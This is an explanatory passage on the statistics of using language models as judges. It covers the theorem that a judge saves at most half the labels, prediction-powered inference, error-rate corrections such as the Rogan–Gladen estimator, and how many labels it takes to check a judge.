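Agreement with the labels can also be misleading. If 90% of a model's answers are right, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time. The false-positive rate is more informative but needs more labels, because only the wrong answers count towards it. If one answer in five is wrong, measuring a false-positive rate of about 20% to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 7,700 labels.

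*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with agreement rate r can overrate or underrate a model by as much as 1 − r. A judge with 85% agreement could therefore be off by up to 15 points, while leading models often differ by only a few.

A judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge grades answers to yes–no questions by whether they match its own, and several models each get right every question the judge gets right, plus some it gets wrong. Each of those extra correct answers lowers a model's score, so the most accurate model scores lowest.

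### Why a judge saves at most half the labels

A developer who wants to know a new model's accuracy could have a judge grade a large number of answers and use a few trusted labels to correct for the judge's errors. A method called prediction-powered inference (PPI) does this by adding two numbers:

- the judge's pass rate on N unlabelled answers
- the average difference between the true score and the judge's verdict on n labelled answers

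The second number corrects for the judge's bias without anyone having to know its cause.

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many labels any such correction can save. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the new model's answers are, even an unlimited supply of verdicts can at most halve the number of labels a measurement needs, for example from 1,000 to 500.

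The theorem applies when answers are either right or wrong and the samples are random. It covers every method that gives an unbiased estimate without modelling how the judge's errors depend on the question.

The first part of the proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates. Unlimited verdicts reveal the judge's pass rate exactly, but that rate depends on three unknowns: the model's accuracy and the judge's two error rates. Only labelled answers can separate them. If ρ is the correlation between verdicts and true scores, labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many labels alone. The second part shows that ρ² is at most ½ for every combination of error rates the assumption allows, so the factor is at most 2.

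To see why the correlation stays low, suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 answers right. The judge rejects all 10 wrong answers but also 10 of the right ones, so its verdicts are right 90% of the time too. Because the judge makes as many mistakes as the model, an answer it rejects is as likely to be right as wrong. Here ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8.

In experiments with 2024 models on the exam-style benchmark MMLU, the factor was often well below 2 and exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

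The limit is looser when the judge is better than the model. For PPI, a judge with half the model's error rate could give a factor of up to 4. Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are also possible where checking is much easier than solving, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator. The theorem is therefore most restrictive for new models that are better than any available judge.

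### Estimating a judge's error rates

Several methods from 2026 use a small labelled sample to estimate how often a judge passes right answers (t) and wrong ones (f). Rearranging Zhou's formula for the pass rate then gives the model's accuracy:

a = (pass rate − f) / (t − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical testing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much the estimator depends on the judge's quality.

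Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70%. A good judge passes 90% of right answers (t) and 30% of wrong ones (f), so it passes 72% of all answers. If the labelled sample gives an f of 35% instead of 30%, the estimated accuracy is 67%. A poor judge with the same t but an f of 70% passes 84% of all answers. If the sample gives its f as 75%, also a five-point error, the estimate is 60%. The correction divides by t − f, so errors matter more as that difference shrinks.

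The judge's error rates on one model's answers may also not hold for another's. Fiedler had the judge Gemma 4 31B grade two models' answers to exam questions. The two models had similar values of t − f on maths (0.64 and 0.67) but not on biology (0.18 and 0.53). Using one model's error rates to correct the other's biology score led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring t − f separately for each model before relying on shared rates. PPI avoids this problem because it already requires labels for each model.

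Each round of training in effect turns the policy into a new model, so error rates measured at the start can soon be out of date, as happened in Zhou's experiment.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a judge's estimated error rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. If the limit is 10% and the judge flags 90% of bad answers and 5% of good ones, a model exactly at the limit would have 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5% of its answers flagged. The researchers set the passing threshold below 13.5% to allow for uncertainty, so that an unsafe model has only about a 5% chance of passing.

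With 10,000 verdicts and 200 labelled answers, 20 of them bad, the formula from Feng and colleagues lowers the threshold to 10.8%. A model needs a true failure rate of about 6.8% to get below that. Testing the 200 labelled answers alone would require an observed failure rate of 6.5%, so the 10,000 verdicts add little. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, a failure rate of 9.3% would be enough. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate those rates the oracle gap. More verdicts would hardly reduce it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

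PPI usually did better than this test in the experiments, but it doesn't show what kind of mistakes the judge makes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes another approach, which includes both error rates in the estimate and can let them vary between groups of answers.

### Labels for training and labels for checking

Labels used for checking need to be more accurate than labels used for training, because wrong labels directly distort the result of a check. Training can work despite many wrong labels, as it did in J-Zero's first round, and Self-Taught Evaluators replaced about 10,000 human-labelled pairs with constructed ones and lost little accuracy.

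The number of labels needed to check a judge depends on the precision required, not on the amount of training data. Measuring 80% agreement to within 2 points takes about 1,540 labels whether the judge learned from 20,000 pairs or 26 million. That is a lot of extra labelling relative to a small training set, but negligible relative to a large one. The labelled answers have to come from the policy that the judge is currently scoring, so repeating the check after each of five rounds would take about 7,700 labels. Checking several kinds of task separately would take more.

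Feng and colleagues warn against using the same labels to choose a judge and to certify a model, because the chosen judge may have scored well on them partly by luck. The same problem arises when developers choose a checkpoint by its benchmark score and then report that score as the result.

Human labels are not automatically trusted labels. Dorner and colleagues note that their theorem applies to any cheap source of verdicts, including crowdworkers. If the crowdworkers' majority verdict is less accurate than the model they are grading, their labels can replace at most half of the expert labels.
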